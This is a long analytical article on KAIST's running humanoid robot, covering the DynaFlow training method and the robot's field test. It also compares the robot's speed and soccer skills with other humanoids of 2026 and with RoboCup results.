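The legs of KAIST's humanoid, without an upper body, moonwalked on a moving belt. At a steady belt speed, the weight shift is no easier than on a floor, because friction depends on how the foot moves relative to the surface under it, and that motion is the same in both cases.

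### DynaFlow

With motion tracking, the reference movement may be physically impossible, and the policy must get as close to it as it can. Park's laboratory published a different approach in September 2025. *DynaFlow* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2025) puts a physics simulator inside the program that generates the movement.

The generator uses flow matching, a technique also used to generate images. During training, the program takes a stretch of example movement X₁ and mixes it with random noise X₀:

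X_t = (1 − t) · X₀ + t · X₁

where t is a random number between 0 and 1. An ordinary flow-matching network learns to recover the movement from the mixture. It can then start from pure noise and produce new movements like the examples. But it learns only what the examples look like, so the feet may pass through the floor or the body may float.

DynaFlow's network generates commands rather than a movement, in the form of 16 sets of target joint angles, enough for about a third of a second. The simulator starts from the robot's current state, applies the commands and computes the resulting movement, which is DynaFlow's output. The training program compares this movement with the example and adjusts the network to reduce the difference.

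The adjustment is possible because the simulator is differentiable, meaning it can calculate how a small change in each command would change the movement. The program can use this to work out which way to change the commands, instead of trying many and seeing which score better, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The examples need to contain only movement, because training finds the commands that reproduce it.

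Every output obeys the simulator's physics, which still differs from real-world physics. For instance, the simulated ground is soft enough that the feet can sink into it slightly.

Lee and colleagues tested DynaFlow on two datasets for the Go1, a four-legged robot from Unitree. One contained about 12,000 five-second simulated movements, all trotting or bounding. The other was a single 2.54-second recording of a galloping German shepherd, retargeted to the robot. In the retargeted movement, the feet went up to 5 cm into the ground, so the robot could not have followed it exactly.

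The methods differed most on the dog recording. An ordinary flow-matching model reproduced the recording's physically impossible features. Adding a separate tracking program made the movement possible, but the result strayed far from the dog's gallop and was too unstable to follow. DynaFlow's version was consistent with the simulated physics and stayed close to the recording. It reduced the body's rocking from nearly 30 degrees to about 20 and kept the order in which the dog's feet landed.

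On the real Go1, DynaFlow computed a new plan ten times a second and ran the robot at up to 2.0 m/s in each gait. The robot also switched smoothly between trotting and bounding at 1.5 m/s, although the examples contained no switches. The gallop worked on the robot without further training too, but in that test the robot didn't rely only on its own sensors, because a motion-capture system in the room measured its body's speed.

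In the hardest test of accuracy, Lee and colleagues computed nine seconds of commands in advance and played them back without replanning (open-loop control). The Go1 traveled 4 meters with each gait and stayed within a corridor 1 meter wide. The joint controllers still corrected joint-angle errors, but nothing corrected the robot's course or balance. The simulator must have matched the robot closely for this to work.

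A humanoid couldn't rely on playback for nearly as long. In the model that treats the body as a weight on a stick, an uncorrected error in the position of the center of mass grows over time as

error = initial error · cosh(t · √(g / h))

With the center of mass at 0.8 meters, an error of 1 millimeter grows to about 17 millimeters after one second and to more than half a meter after two. Stepping changes how the error grows, but steps planned in advance can't account for an error that appears later. On a humanoid, DynaFlow would have to keep replanning, as it did in most of the Go1 tests.

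James-Rodil wrote that with DynaFlow a worker could show a robot a task once and the robot could learn to repeat it. The gallop gives this some support, since the robot learned it from a single recording. But that recording came from motion capture and was retargeted, and the training run that Lee and colleagues describe took about three hours on a graphics card. More importantly, galloping doesn't involve any objects. To turn a valve, a robot has to find it and push hard enough to turn it, and a recording of the worker's joints doesn't show where the valve will be on another day or how much it resists.

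Lee and colleagues list humanoids and object handling as future work, although their video includes a preliminary demonstration with a ball. Learning a job from one demonstration is still a goal of the research, and the published tests fall far short of it.

### What KAIST has disclosed about the humanoid

KAIST has not published the method it used to train the humanoid's movements. James-Rodil reports that the team combined reinforcement learning with human movement data, which could mean motion tracking, AMP or a mixture of the two. Asia Business Daily's September 2025 article on the legs mentions the team's own reinforcement learning algorithm, but no human recordings. Popular Science's interview with Park doesn't mention recordings either.

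정 (2026) reported in *국감 현장에서 '문워크' 춘 휴머노이드* ("The humanoid that moonwalked at the parliamentary audit") that a lawmaker introduced the humanoid at a parliamentary audit in October 2026 and said its AI had learned the movements by itself. That description fits any kind of reinforcement learning, whether or not it uses recordings of human movement.

DynaFlow probably wasn't the method used to train the humanoid. The KAIST Dynamic Robot Control & Design Laboratory lists it as a paper for ICRA 2026, a robotics conference, and its published hardware tests all used the Go1. The Robotics and AI Institute funded that work, while a South Korean ministry funded the humanoid project.

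Motion tracking is the most likely explanation for the moonwalk, which needs a fixed sequence of steps and an unusual way of shifting weight. The reference motion could have come from a dancer, an animator or an optimization program. The running is harder to attribute because either imitation method could produce it, and HOUND ran on its hind legs with barrier rewards and no recordings.

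## The field test of spring 2026

The v0.7 video must have been out by 25 March 2026, because Tech Edition's article about it was online by then. Fox News published its account, by James-Rodil, on 5 April. Neither article gives the date of the test. The KAIST laboratory's *News & Updates* page lists a feature on the humanoid by the broadcaster YTN Science and the July 2026 paper on HOUND, but has no entry for the field test. Park's April interview with Popular Science doesn't mention it either.

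The two articles describe slightly different things.

| Action | Described by | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Walking and jogging | Tech Edition | Speed |
| Sprint across the soccer field | James-Rodil | Distance and time |
| Change of direction | James-Rodil | Speed and sharpness of the turn |
| Jumping | Both | Height |
| Moonwalk | Both | Distance and type of surface |
| Kick toward the goal | Both | Distance to the goal, and whether the ball went in |

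James-Rodil mentions the sprint, the kick and the turn in one sentence, which reads as though the robot did all three in a single run, but the article doesn't state that it did.

Anyone with unedited footage could fill in some of the missing numbers. On a standard soccer field the penalty area is 16.5 meters deep, and a robot running at 3.25 m/s would cross it in 5.1 seconds. At 30 frames a second, even a timing error of four frames would change the result by less than 3%, as long as the video plays at its true speed and both lines are visible. The height of a jump follows from the time in the air, t:

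height = g · t² / 8

A jump lasting 0.3 seconds reaches a height of about 11 cm, and one lasting 0.4 seconds reaches about 20 cm. Neither article includes a measurement like this.

### Numbers from the year before

James-Rodil gives a top speed of about 7.3 miles per hour, which is the 3.25 m/s that KAIST announced in September 2025. The other figures in the article match that announcement too. Five foot five is 165 cm, 165 pounds is 75 kg, and "steps taller than a foot" are the height differences of more than 30 cm.

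The article gives no speed measured on the soccer field, although a reader could easily assume that the 7.3 mph next to a picture of the robot running on grass was measured there. The weight of 75 kg is also an older figure. KAIST gave it when the robot was only a pair of legs, and v0.7 has an upper body.

The real speed on the field may well have been lower, since HOUND was slower on an athletics track than on a treadmill.

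### What was harder than in the laboratory

On a field, unlike on September's treadmill, the robot has to speed up, steer and stop.

How hard the change of direction was depends on numbers that nobody has published. To follow a curve of radius r at speed v, a runner needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r and has to lean into the turn to balance it. On a curve with a radius of 3 meters, the difference between a sprint and a jog is large:

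| Speed | Sideways acceleration | Lean | Sideways grip needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.25 m/s | 3.5 m/s² | 20° | 36% of body weight |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.75 m/s² | 4° | 8% of body weight |

Turning is therefore much easier for a robot that slows to a jog first than for one that turns at full speed. James-Rodil's phrase "without hesitation" suggests v0.7 didn't stop before turning, but it could still have slowed a lot.

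The upper body puts more weight above the robot's hips, which makes running and jumping a better test of its motors. The robot has now done both, so its knees are strong enough to do so at some speed.

In other ways a soccer field is an easy place to test a blind robot, because it is flat and open, with no stairs or debris to trip over. The September robot had already crossed scattered debris indoors. It had also moonwalked, so the moonwalk in the new video mainly shows that the movement still works with an upper body attached.

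### "Controlled and repeatable"

According to James-Rodil, the robot's movement stands out for how "controlled and repeatable" it appears outside a laboratory. The article adds that the robot performs its moves over and over without a slip. The video is much better evidence of control than of repeatability.

A run of several seconds is very unlikely to be luck, because balance errors grow so fast that a robot still upright after five seconds of running must have corrected many of them. The jump and the kick are weaker evidence of balance control, since they last only about a second.

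Showing that the robot can repeat its movements reliably requires a record of every attempt, including falls and human interventions, and ideally an unbroken video of each one. Neither article gives the number of attempts or falls, or says whether the footage is uncut. KAIST's news page doesn't give these numbers either, though its entry on HOUND's record includes the distance, time and average speed.

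Even a perfect score would prove less than it seems to. If a robot fails with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians often ask how large p could be before such a streak would have less than a 5% chance of happening. The answer is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Successes in a row, no failures | Failure rate that is still possible at 95% confidence |
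|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A robot that misses or falls about one time in four could therefore still make ten clean kicks out of ten. HOUND completed all nine of its 100-meter attempts, and by this calculation its failure rate could have been as high as 28%.

This calculation also assumes that the team counted every attempt, but people usually publish the good takes. If the robot fell on half of its attempts and the team tried ten times, the chance of getting at least one clean take would be 99.9%. A video of that take would look the same as one of a robot that never falls.

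Editing can also hide failures by joining moves that were filmed separately. Suppose the robot runs, turns, jumps, moonwalks and kicks, and succeeds at each 80% of the time. It would complete all five in a row only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). But a team that films each move separately would need an average of only 1.25 attempts per move, or about six in total, to get five good takes.

The published material doesn't show whether KAIST's robot succeeds 60% or 99% of the time, but that gap isn't evidence that the robot fell often. IEEE Spectrum's *Video Friday*, a weekly selection of robotics clips, raised a similar concern in 2026. It praised a humanoid demonstration by the company LimX Dynamics, but the writer expressed distrust of demonstrations that work really well once and only pretty well the other times.

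### Who steered, and was there a cable?

A person probably steered v0.7 by remote control. The running controllers that Park's laboratory has described follow a speed command, which an operator supplied with a joystick for the hopper. If v0.7 runs on proprioception alone, it can't detect the goal or the edge of the field, so a person must either steer it or program its route in advance. Neither article describes the robot planning its own path.

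The running would still be just as impressive, because the operator doesn't move the legs. With a joystick, a person can command a speed of three meters per second to the left, but can't choose 12 leg-joint angles many times a second or catch a stumble. The robot would balance on its own and depend on a person for everything else.

A cable is less likely. Overhead cables like those in the September video need something to hang from, and following a robot across a soccer field would require a rolling frame or a person running alongside with a pole. Neither writer mentions a frame or a pole. Unlike the hopper, the robot probably carried its own battery and computer. A thin handheld safety line is harder to rule out for the slower movements, such as the moonwalk.

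Running without a safety line risks damaging the robot. If a 165 cm robot toppled stiffly, like a pole, its head would hit the ground at about 7 m/s, the same speed as in a 2.5-meter drop. Bending at the knees or landing on the arms would soften the fall, but it could still break something expensive. If the team did let the robot sprint unsupported, they presumably expected it to stay up most of the time, which is indirect evidence of reliability but doesn't measure it.

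### How the robot found the ball

According to a caption in James-Rodil's article, the robot "tracks and kicks a soccer ball with precise foot placement". According to the article's text, it crosses uneven terrain by internal sensing, without relying on cameras. Both can be true, because a robot could walk without cameras and still use one to find a ball. But neither article describes a camera, and joint sensors can't detect a ball until the foot touches it.

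The precision a kick requires helps narrow down the explanations. A soccer ball is about 22 cm across, and the hopper's foot is 10 cm wide. If v0.7's foot is the same size, it misses the ball when it passes more than 16 cm to the side of the ball's center. A blind robot that starts 10 meters away and heads just one degree off course ends up 17 cm to the side. If it misjudges its speed by 0.1 m/s during a three-second run, its estimate of the distance covered is off by 30 cm, and it swings its foot in the wrong place.

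So a blind robot couldn't reliably run up from a distance and hit the ball unless someone corrected its course. From one step away the task is easy, because a one-degree heading error over half a meter puts the robot less than a centimeter off, and a person can place the ball where a rehearsed kick will meet it. An operator could also steer the robot to the ball by eye and then press a button to start the kick.

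*Kicking Like Humans*, a report on robot soccer, makes the same distinction. It sorts the skills of humanoid players into three levels. Running and kicking a stationary ball are in the first, which requires only proprioception. Dribbling is in the second, where the robot has to perceive its surroundings. Everything the two articles describe fits the first level, provided the ball was stationary.

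The ball hardly disturbs the robot's balance. It weighs about 0.43 kg, so if it leaves the foot at 10 m/s, it changes the speed of a 75 kg robot by less than 0.06 m/s. The robot would have to shift its support by less than 2 cm, according to the stepping rule for a weight on a stick, and that is well within the length of a foot. Swinging a 12 kg leg while standing on the other disturbs the robot's balance far more, with or without a ball. The team could have trained the kick as a leg swing, without any ball in the simulation.

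Most likely, then, the ball lay still, a person lined up the robot and the ball, and the caption writer used "tracks" to describe how the picture looks. Moving the ball half a meter to the side after the robot has started its approach, with the operator's hands off the controls, would help settle the question. If the robot adjusts its steps and still hits the ball, it must be getting the ball's position from its own camera or from sensors around the field.

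### One policy or several

KAIST has not published how many policies v0.7 uses. The laboratory has used a single controller for HOUND's 100-meter record and separate policies for the hopper's hops and its flip.

One policy could plausibly handle v0.7's walking, jogging, running and turning, since these differ mainly in the commanded speed and direction. The moonwalk and the kick, however, are fixed sequences, and the moonwalk requires sliding the foot, which a running policy should learn to avoid. One network can learn all of these movements if it also receives a signal for which one to perform, but separate policies are simpler to train and fix. v0.7 most likely uses one policy for getting around and one or more for the moonwalk and kick, with an operator switching between them.

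Switching between policies can be difficult. If a kicking policy was trained only from a standing start, the robot may fall when that policy takes over at a 3 m/s run. Having the robot stand still between movements mostly avoids the problem. James-Rodil writes that transitions between actions feel smoother, but good switching, a single policy or video editing could give that impression. An uncut take of the robot running up to the ball, kicking it and running on would show that it can manage the transition, but not whether it uses one policy or two.

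HOUND's gait-switching controller, which KAIST announced in July 2026, doesn't need such a hand-over. But it came out about four months after the v0.7 video, so it is better evidence of where the laboratory's methods are heading than of what the humanoid used in March.

### Whose robot it is

Tech Edition credits v0.7 to Park's Dynamic Robot Control and Design Laboratory but describes the robot as part of a broader program on "collaborative intelligence" led by another KAIST professor, Young Jae Jang. James-Rodil mentions only Park's team.

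The evidence for Park is strong. The KAIST Dynamic Robot Control & Design Laboratory lists the humanoid among its own robots, and KAIST named Park's team and the Hubo Lab when it announced the legs in 2025. Park is a professor of mechanical engineering. Jang works in industrial and systems engineering, and his program deals with a different problem, collaborative intelligence, on which he has led research since 2016. Asia Business Daily's *KAIST Wins Bid for "Physical AI Core Technology Demonstration" Pilot Project* describes this as technology that lets many robots and automated machines in a factory work toward shared goals. The Ministry of Science and ICT funds Jang's project, while the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy funded the humanoid.

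The mix-up may come from the timing. KAIST's *World's First AI-Managed Unmanned Factory Implemented... Construction of Physical AI KAIROS* announced Jang's new test factory on 23 March 2026, and Tech Edition's article was online by 25 March. The factory also contains humanoids, and KAIST presented it as "physical AI" (AI that controls machines in the real world), the same term Tech Edition uses for v0.7. But the factory's humanoids come from a company called Arobot, according to Digital Today.

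The name KAIROS can also cause confusion. A photograph in Asia Business Daily's *The "K-Moonshot" Project* shows researchers at KIST, a separate institute in Seoul, inspecting the hand of a humanoid called Kairos. This humanoid is different from both Jang's factory and Park's robot.

Park's group may have a formal tie to Jang's program, as research groups at one university often do. But Tech Edition's description of systems that keep learning from real-time feedback is about Jang's program and shouldn't be taken as a description of v0.7. The controllers Park's laboratory has described for HOUND's sprint and for the hopper finished learning in simulation before they ran on the robots.

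## How its running and kicking compare with other humanoids of 2026

The KAIST humanoid is not among the fastest humanoids of 2026. At 3.25 m/s, the speed KAIST announced for the legs in September 2025, it would take 31 seconds to cover 100 meters. A humanoid from the Chinese company Noetix Robotics ran that distance in 14 seconds, and the winner of a robot race in Beijing in August took 8.64 seconds. Several teams also have humanoids that find a soccer ball with their own cameras and play full matches, while KAIST has shown a single kick toward a goal.

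### The Noetix sprint

Other robots ran faster than Noetix's, but Huang and colleagues published a paper in October 2026 explaining how it learned to run. The robot is 1.8 m tall and has ten motors in its legs, one in its waist and six in its arms. The researchers measured 100 m on an athletics track with a tape and timed the run from video frames. The robot took 14 seconds, an average of 7.14 m/s.

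That average is slightly higher than the 7.0 m/s the team had commanded. Rounding may explain part of the difference, since a time between 13.5 and 14.5 seconds means an average between 6.9 and 7.4 m/s. But a robot starting from a standstill loses time speeding up, and if it accelerated at 4 m/s², it would have to reach about 7.7 m/s to finish in 14 seconds. So it either ran faster than commanded or was already moving when it crossed the start line. Huang and colleagues don't describe the start.

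The team ran the sprint with a lightened, 60 kg version of the robot. The usual 70 kg version leaned its trunk more than 25 degrees into a turn at a commanded speed of 5.5 m/s. If the whole body had leaned that far, the lean would have balanced a curve with a radius of about 6.6 m. The real curve was probably wider, because the trunk can lean further than the rest of the body. The paper gives no measured ground speed for the turn, so only the sprint has a reliable speed.

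A smaller robot (1.36 m and 40 kg) trained with the same method ran 100 m in 22 seconds, or 4.55 m/s. That is still 40% faster than the KAIST humanoid's treadmill speed.

### Three changes to the training

Above about 4 m/s, foot impacts shake the robot so strongly that a single set of sensor readings is a poor guide to what the body is doing. Noetix's policy therefore receives the last ten sets, which cover 0.2 seconds. Huang and colleagues processed them with attention, a mechanism best known from language models, rather than feeding them to an ordinary network as one long list of numbers. For each moment, the network calculates how relevant each earlier moment is, then averages the earlier moments, weighted by relevance.

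To test this change, the team swapped in other networks and commanded each simulated robot to run at 6.5 m/s, although training had only gone up to 5.5. The ordinary network reached only about 6.0 m/s. The network with attention reached 6.5, but so did three older designs for handling a history of readings, so attention wasn't necessary for speed in a straight line. Attention did help in turns, where it let the robot run a circle with a radius of 24 m. With two of the older designs the robot needed about 44 and 53 m, and with another it fell.

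Another change concerns how the robot learns to turn. Engineers usually reward a robot for matching a commanded turn rate. But a runner's torso twists left and right with every stride, so at high speed the measured turn rate swings back and forth even when the robot runs straight. The usual reward then penalizes a motion the robot needs. Huang and colleagues replaced it, above 2 m/s, with a reward for traveling in the right direction:

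heading reward = exp(−e / 0.49) − 0.1 · e

where e is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the robot's direction of travel and its target direction. A robot that is 10 degrees off earns 0.97, one that is 60 degrees off earns 0.31, and one that is 90 degrees off earns almost nothing. The direction of travel is a steadier signal than the turn rate because the body is heavy, and the brief sideways forces of each step largely cancel out.

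In simulation, the team commanded a turn that should have produced a circle with a radius of 18.6 m. The robot trained on direction ran a circle with a radius of 24 m. The one trained on turn rate stayed nearly upright and ran a circle with a radius of 147 m, too wide to follow the bends of a standard athletics track, which have a radius of about 37 m.

The last change gives each skill its own discriminator, the network that scores motion style in adversarial motion priors. With one shared discriminator, a robot told to turn on the spot rotated at 0.08 radians per second instead of 0.6 and kept both feet on the ground 97% of the time. With separate discriminators, it reached 0.59 and kept both feet down 32% of the time, almost exactly matching the human recordings. Under the shared discriminator, turning correctly earned only about 0.03 more reward per step than not turning. A discriminator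 for turning alone raised the difference to between 0.10 and 0.12, enough for the robot to learn the footwork.

All of these comparisons were in simulation, unlike KAIST's test of the motor limit on HOUND. The Noetix sprint shows that the full method works on hardware, but not how much each change contributed there.

The robot also sprinted close to its limits. Huang and colleagues pushed the simulated robot hard enough to change its speed by 1 m/s. It recovered from every push at 5.5 m/s, but at 6.5 m/s it recovered from 72% of the sideways pushes and 56% of the backward ones. At the highest speed they tested on hardware, the hips and knees used about 99% of their permitted torque.

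### What the motors suggest about KAIST's top speed

Noetix reports that its leg joints reach 330 newton-meters of torque, and 19 radians per second without a load. KAIST reports a calculated peak of 320 newton-meters and a top speed of about 10 radians per second for the knee unit it built in 2025. The torques are nearly the same, but Noetix's joint can turn almost twice as fast. If torque falls off with speed in the same way in both, Noetix's joint can also deliver about twice the power.

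A runner needs much of that speed while the foot is in the air, when the knee has to fold so that the foot clears the ground, then straighten before landing. Folding by 90 degrees and straightening again takes at least 0.31 seconds at 10 radians per second and at least 0.16 seconds at 19, not counting the time the joint needs to speed up and slow down. A robot with slower knees has to take fewer steps per second or lift its feet less.

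While the foot is on the ground, the leg has to swing backward under the body. With an 86 cm leg, the hip must turn at 3.8 radians per second for the robot to run at 3.25 m/s, and at 8.3 radians per second for 7.14 m/s. If KAIST's hip motors are like the knee unit, they should have plenty of torque left at the lower speed and very little at the higher one. The KAIST humanoid could therefore probably run somewhat faster than 3.25 m/s but would struggle to match Noetix's 7.14 m/s.

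This is only a hint, because KAIST hasn't published the specifications of the motors in v0.7. The same motor turns faster on a higher battery voltage, and the linkage between the motor and the knee can change the speed at the joint. Weight matters too, and the lightened Noetix robot has 5.5 newton-meters of peak torque per kilogram of body weight, while a 75 kg KAIST robot with the 2025 knee would have 4.3. Speed also depends on the controller. HOUND reached 6.5 m/s with one controller and 4.5 m/s with another, on the same motors.

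### Faster than people, in a straight line

The fastest times of 2026 come from races. About 2,000 robots from 16 countries took part in the second World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August, according to Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt*. Tiangong Ultra, built by the Beijing company X-Humanoid, won the 100 m final for large robots in 8.64 seconds (Global Times, *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s*, 2026), an average of 11.6 m/s. Usain Bolt's record is 9.58 seconds. According to Live Science, the robots' times don't officially replace human records because the robots competed in separate categories and under different conditions.

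Humanoid running improved unusually fast within a year. In 2025, a Unitree H1 won the 400 m in 88 seconds (Popa, *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record*, 2026). In 2026, Tiangong Ultra won the same event in 38.15 seconds (Global Times, *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'*, 2026).

Lightning, a humanoid from the smartphone maker Honor, had already kept up such speeds for a half-marathon. On 19 April it finished the race in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to the Associated Press's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). It averaged 7.0 m/s over 21 km, about the speed of Noetix's robot over 100 m. The 2025 winner took 2 hours and 40 minutes, and only six of that year's 21 robots finished, according to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026).

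Lightning steered itself, while another robot of the same type finished sooner, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, under remote control. The organizers multiply remote-controlled times by 1.2, according to Globeistan's *Humanoid robot wins half marathon* (2026), which raises this one to almost 58 minutes. About 40% of the teams entered the self-steering category. A person probably steered v0.7 across the soccer field, which was still normal practice in 2026.

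Size doesn't explain most of the difference in speed. Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) gives Lightning's height as five and a half feet, or 168 cm, just 3 cm more than KAIST's robot. Honor later lengthened Lightning's legs by 10 cm to 1.05 m for the August games, according to Popa. Even if speed rose in proportion to leg length, legs that long would take KAIST's robot only from 3.25 to about 4.0 m/s, while Lightning averaged 11.2 m/s when it ran the 100 m in 8.94 seconds.

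The racers were much worse at stopping. ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) reports that when Tiangong Ultra set an earlier record of 8.86 seconds on 25 August, it hit the padded barrier at the finish and fell with sparks flying from its waist. After the final a day later, the robots collapsed one by one and people carried some away on stretchers, according to Xinhua's *Programmed to win, built to push the limits* (2026). A robot that slows at 3 m/s² needs 22 m to stop from 11.6 m/s.

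Dennis Hong, a roboticist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told the Associated Press that the speed was a significant milestone because balance, impacts and the robot's strength all become harder to manage as it runs faster. But he thought the fall raised more important questions, such as whether a robot can stop safely, notice an obstacle and recover from a mistake. KAIST's video is more relevant to those questions than a sprint is, since it shows v0.7 changing direction and moving in several different ways. But unlike a race, the video has no clock or measured distance.

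KAIST isn't unusual in this. *GaitSpan* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the models behind humanoid running demonstrations are often unavailable, and that the robots may have trained for only a narrow range of speeds. Its controller extends a finished walking policy by speeding up the rhythm of the steps, rewarding the bounce and flight of a run, and adding a second network to correct the remaining errors. The result is a single policy that goes from walking to running on five different humanoids. With commands up to about 2.2 m/s, it is slower than KAIST's legs on the treadmill, but other researchers can see how it works.

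### From a kick to a soccer game

The ball that v0.7 kicked was probably lying still. To kick a still ball, the robot has to balance on one leg while it swings the other. A robot playing soccer also has to find the ball, often while its head is shaking, and approach it so that the standing foot lands in the right spot. If the ball is rolling, the robot has to start its swing before the ball arrives. Opponents may take the ball, or knock the robot over so that it has to get up.

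Boston Dynamics' Atlas has performed a much harder kick than KAIST's robot, though the published accounts don't show that it can do everything else KAIST's robot does. In June 2026 the company, which belongs to Hyundai, explained how it had taught Atlas the "Ghost Rabona" for a World Cup advertising campaign. In a rabona, the kicking leg crosses behind the standing leg, and the "ghost" version adds a feint first. Lee (2026) reports in *Hyundai Motor's soccer robot learns year of skills in 1 day* that engineers recorded professional players with motion capture, adapted the movements to Atlas's body, and trained the robot in thousands of simulations at once. This gave it about a year of practice in 24 hours.

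KAIST's Park gave a similar figure, a year of practice in about four hours, but the two are hard to compare. Boston Dynamics' year in 24 hours is 365 hours of practice every hour, so with 1,000 simulations, each would run at only about a third of normal speed. The company may use a slower, more detailed simulator, or the year may be a loose estimate of how long a person would need to practice, which is how Lee describes it.

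Lee also writes that Atlas performed the moves reliably on its first attempt, but the Korean broadcaster KNN reports in *아틀라스, 고스트 라보나킥 비결 공개* ("Atlas's Ghost Rabona secret revealed", 2026) that most of them were stable from the first run. Neither gives the number of attempts or mentions a camera that guides the foot to the ball. Atlas may have learned to reproduce a player's movement with the ball in a known place. That would be the same kind of task as v0.7's kick, but with a far more difficult movement. Boston Dynamics has since moved on to other stunts, including a spinning jump on wheels in November, according to The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot pulls off 360-degree spinning jump on wheels* (2026).

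### A robot that finds the ball itself

Less than a week after the Atlas film, a much smaller robot drew attention by kicking a ball hard enough to dent a wall. SBS Star's *Wall 'Dented'… Humanoid Robot's Powerful Shot Stuns Viewers* (2026) describes it as a Chinese robot, 1.2 m tall and about 30 kg, that can reportedly track the ball, dribble, pass, shoot and stand up after a fall. The article doesn't name the robot, but it is almost certainly the T1 from Booster Robotics in Beijing, because Booster published the video and the size matches. The article also mentions gold and silver medals at a 2025 tournament in Brazil. RoboCup, the annual robot soccer championship, was held in Brazil that year, and Tsinghua University beat China Agricultural University 5–3 in the adult-size final. CGTN (2025) reports that Tsinghua played with T1 robots.

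The evidence for the T1's soccer skills is much stronger than a viral video. *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that Tsinghua's team used in its matches. Software finds the ball in images from a camera on the robot's head and calculates the ball's position on the field 25 times a second. A single policy uses that position, the joint readings and the direction of the goal to control the whole body, including the head, so the robot can search for the ball and keep it in view.

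While the robot was moving, the camera's estimates of the ball's position were typically off by 34 cm, more than the length of the robot's foot. The team therefore trained the robot with a simulated camera that made similar mistakes and sometimes lost the ball. Part of the network estimated the ball's true position from the last second of readings, much as the estimator on KAIST's hopper estimated that robot's speed. This cut the error to 19 cm. When the researchers trained this part separately afterward, its estimates were no better than the raw ones, so the policy had to learn to move and to locate the ball at the same time.

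The robot steps faster as it nears the ball. Far away, a cycle of two steps takes 0.7 to 0.8 seconds. Near the ball it takes 0.3 to 0.4, which gives the robot more chances to correct where its feet land. The kick is part of the last step, so the robot doesn't stop to line itself up. From 1.5 m away, it kicked the ball after about 1.5 seconds, regardless of the kick's direction. A conventional program with hand-written rules took 2 seconds for a forward kick and about 5 for a kick in the opposite direction.

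Wang and colleagues gave the real robot ten attempts from each of several ball positions. It scored in about 80% to 90% of attempts from the front part of the field and 60% to 70% from further back, and never fell. It could kick again if the ball stayed in play, so an attempt could include more than one kick. Distance makes scoring harder mainly because the goal covers a smaller angle. From midfield, 7 m from the 2.6 m wide goal, the ball has to travel within about 10 degrees of the line to the goal's center.

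The robot still has difficulty with rolling balls. In simulation, it scored more than half the time when the ball rolled at up to 0.5 m/s, which is slower than a stroll, and did worse at higher speeds. When it lost sight of the ball for up to 0.3 seconds just before the kick, long enough for a ball at 0.5 m/s to roll 15 cm, it still hit the ball more than 90% of the time but scored in only a little more than half of those attempts. When it lost sight of the ball for longer, it missed the ball in about 40% of attempts.

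Xu, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input*, tested another way of coping with a bad camera on the same type of robot. They first trained a "teacher" policy that received the exact positions of the ball and the goal. It learned to chase the ball, then to kick it, earning more reward the faster the ball moved toward the goal. They then trained a "student" policy to copy the teacher using delayed and noisy positions. Finally, the student trained by trial and error with the same imperfect data.

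In simulation, the student scored 52% of the time after copying the teacher and 80% after the last stage, when it practiced on its own. The teacher, with its perfect view, scored 81%. Practice had therefore removed almost all of the camera's disadvantage, at least in a simulation where the team had designed the camera's errors itself. On the real robot, the student scored 10 times in 15 attempts from five ball positions. That is fewer than Wang and colleagues' robot scored from the front of the field, but the positions and rules were different. With only three attempts from each position, a single miss also makes a large difference.

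Both controllers became possible only recently. In 2024, Google DeepMind published a study in which small humanoids learned to play soccer by reinforcement learning. As Wang and colleagues explain, the robots' controller depended on a motion-capture system in the room. A later version used the robot's own camera, but it needed a detailed model of the place where it would play. The T1 played on grass, soil, asphalt and rubber without extra training.

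The T1's controller covers only part of the game, though. It receives the positions of the ball and the goal but not of other players, so it can't decide to pass or avoid a defender. In training, the simulation used random pushes in place of collisions. Each simulated attempt ended if the robot fell, so the robot needs another controller to get back up. Wang and colleagues write that their policy can't dribble or trap the ball because its reward favors scoring. The dribbling and passing that SBS Star describes must therefore come from other software, if the robot can do them well at all.

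### RoboCup and the choice to build a robot

At RoboCup 2026, held in early July in Incheon, South Korea, robots had to combine these skills with teamwork. UT Austin (2026) describes robots that found the ball, moved around the field and reacted to opponents without a human operator. 刘 and 魏 (2026) report in *成功卫冕！中国队夺得2026年RoboCup机器人世界杯冠军* ("Chinese team defends its RoboCup title") that Tsinghua's T1 robots again beat those of China Agricultural University in the final of the large division, this time 6–2. Smith (2026) reports in *#RoboCup2026* that Germany's B-Human won the middle division and Wuhan University's Invic won the small one.

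On 5 July, two German teams played the first eleven-a-side match between humanoids, which B-Human won 4–0 against HTWK Robots, according to RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026). The match was a much harder test of seeing and deciding than anything in KAIST's video, but it didn't test fast running, which the soccer papers barely measure.

Booster Robotics made the robots for both of those teams and for the winners of all three divisions. 刘 and 魏 count 38 teams using Booster robots, up from five a year earlier. The large division grew from four teams to 22. Booster told Jiang (2026, *Chinese team defends RoboCup 2026 title*) that teams used to spend much of their effort building robots from scratch and can now concentrate on vision, decisions and teamwork. Booster has a commercial interest in this claim, but the division's growth supports it.

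Park's team still builds its robot from scratch. This takes years, which helps explain why KAIST has less to show on the soccer field than groups that started with a finished robot. But it also lets the team change the hardware. If the knees are too slow, the team can wind the motor differently or choose another gear ratio. Honor's longer legs show how useful that freedom can be. A laboratory that buys a T1 can retrain it but largely has to accept its motors.

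The other robots in the table all come from companies. It is a considerable engineering achievement for a university group to build a human-sized robot with its own actuators and get it to run and jump, even though the robot's published speed is less than a third of the fastest robot's.

| Robot | Size | Speed and how it was measured | Ball skill | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
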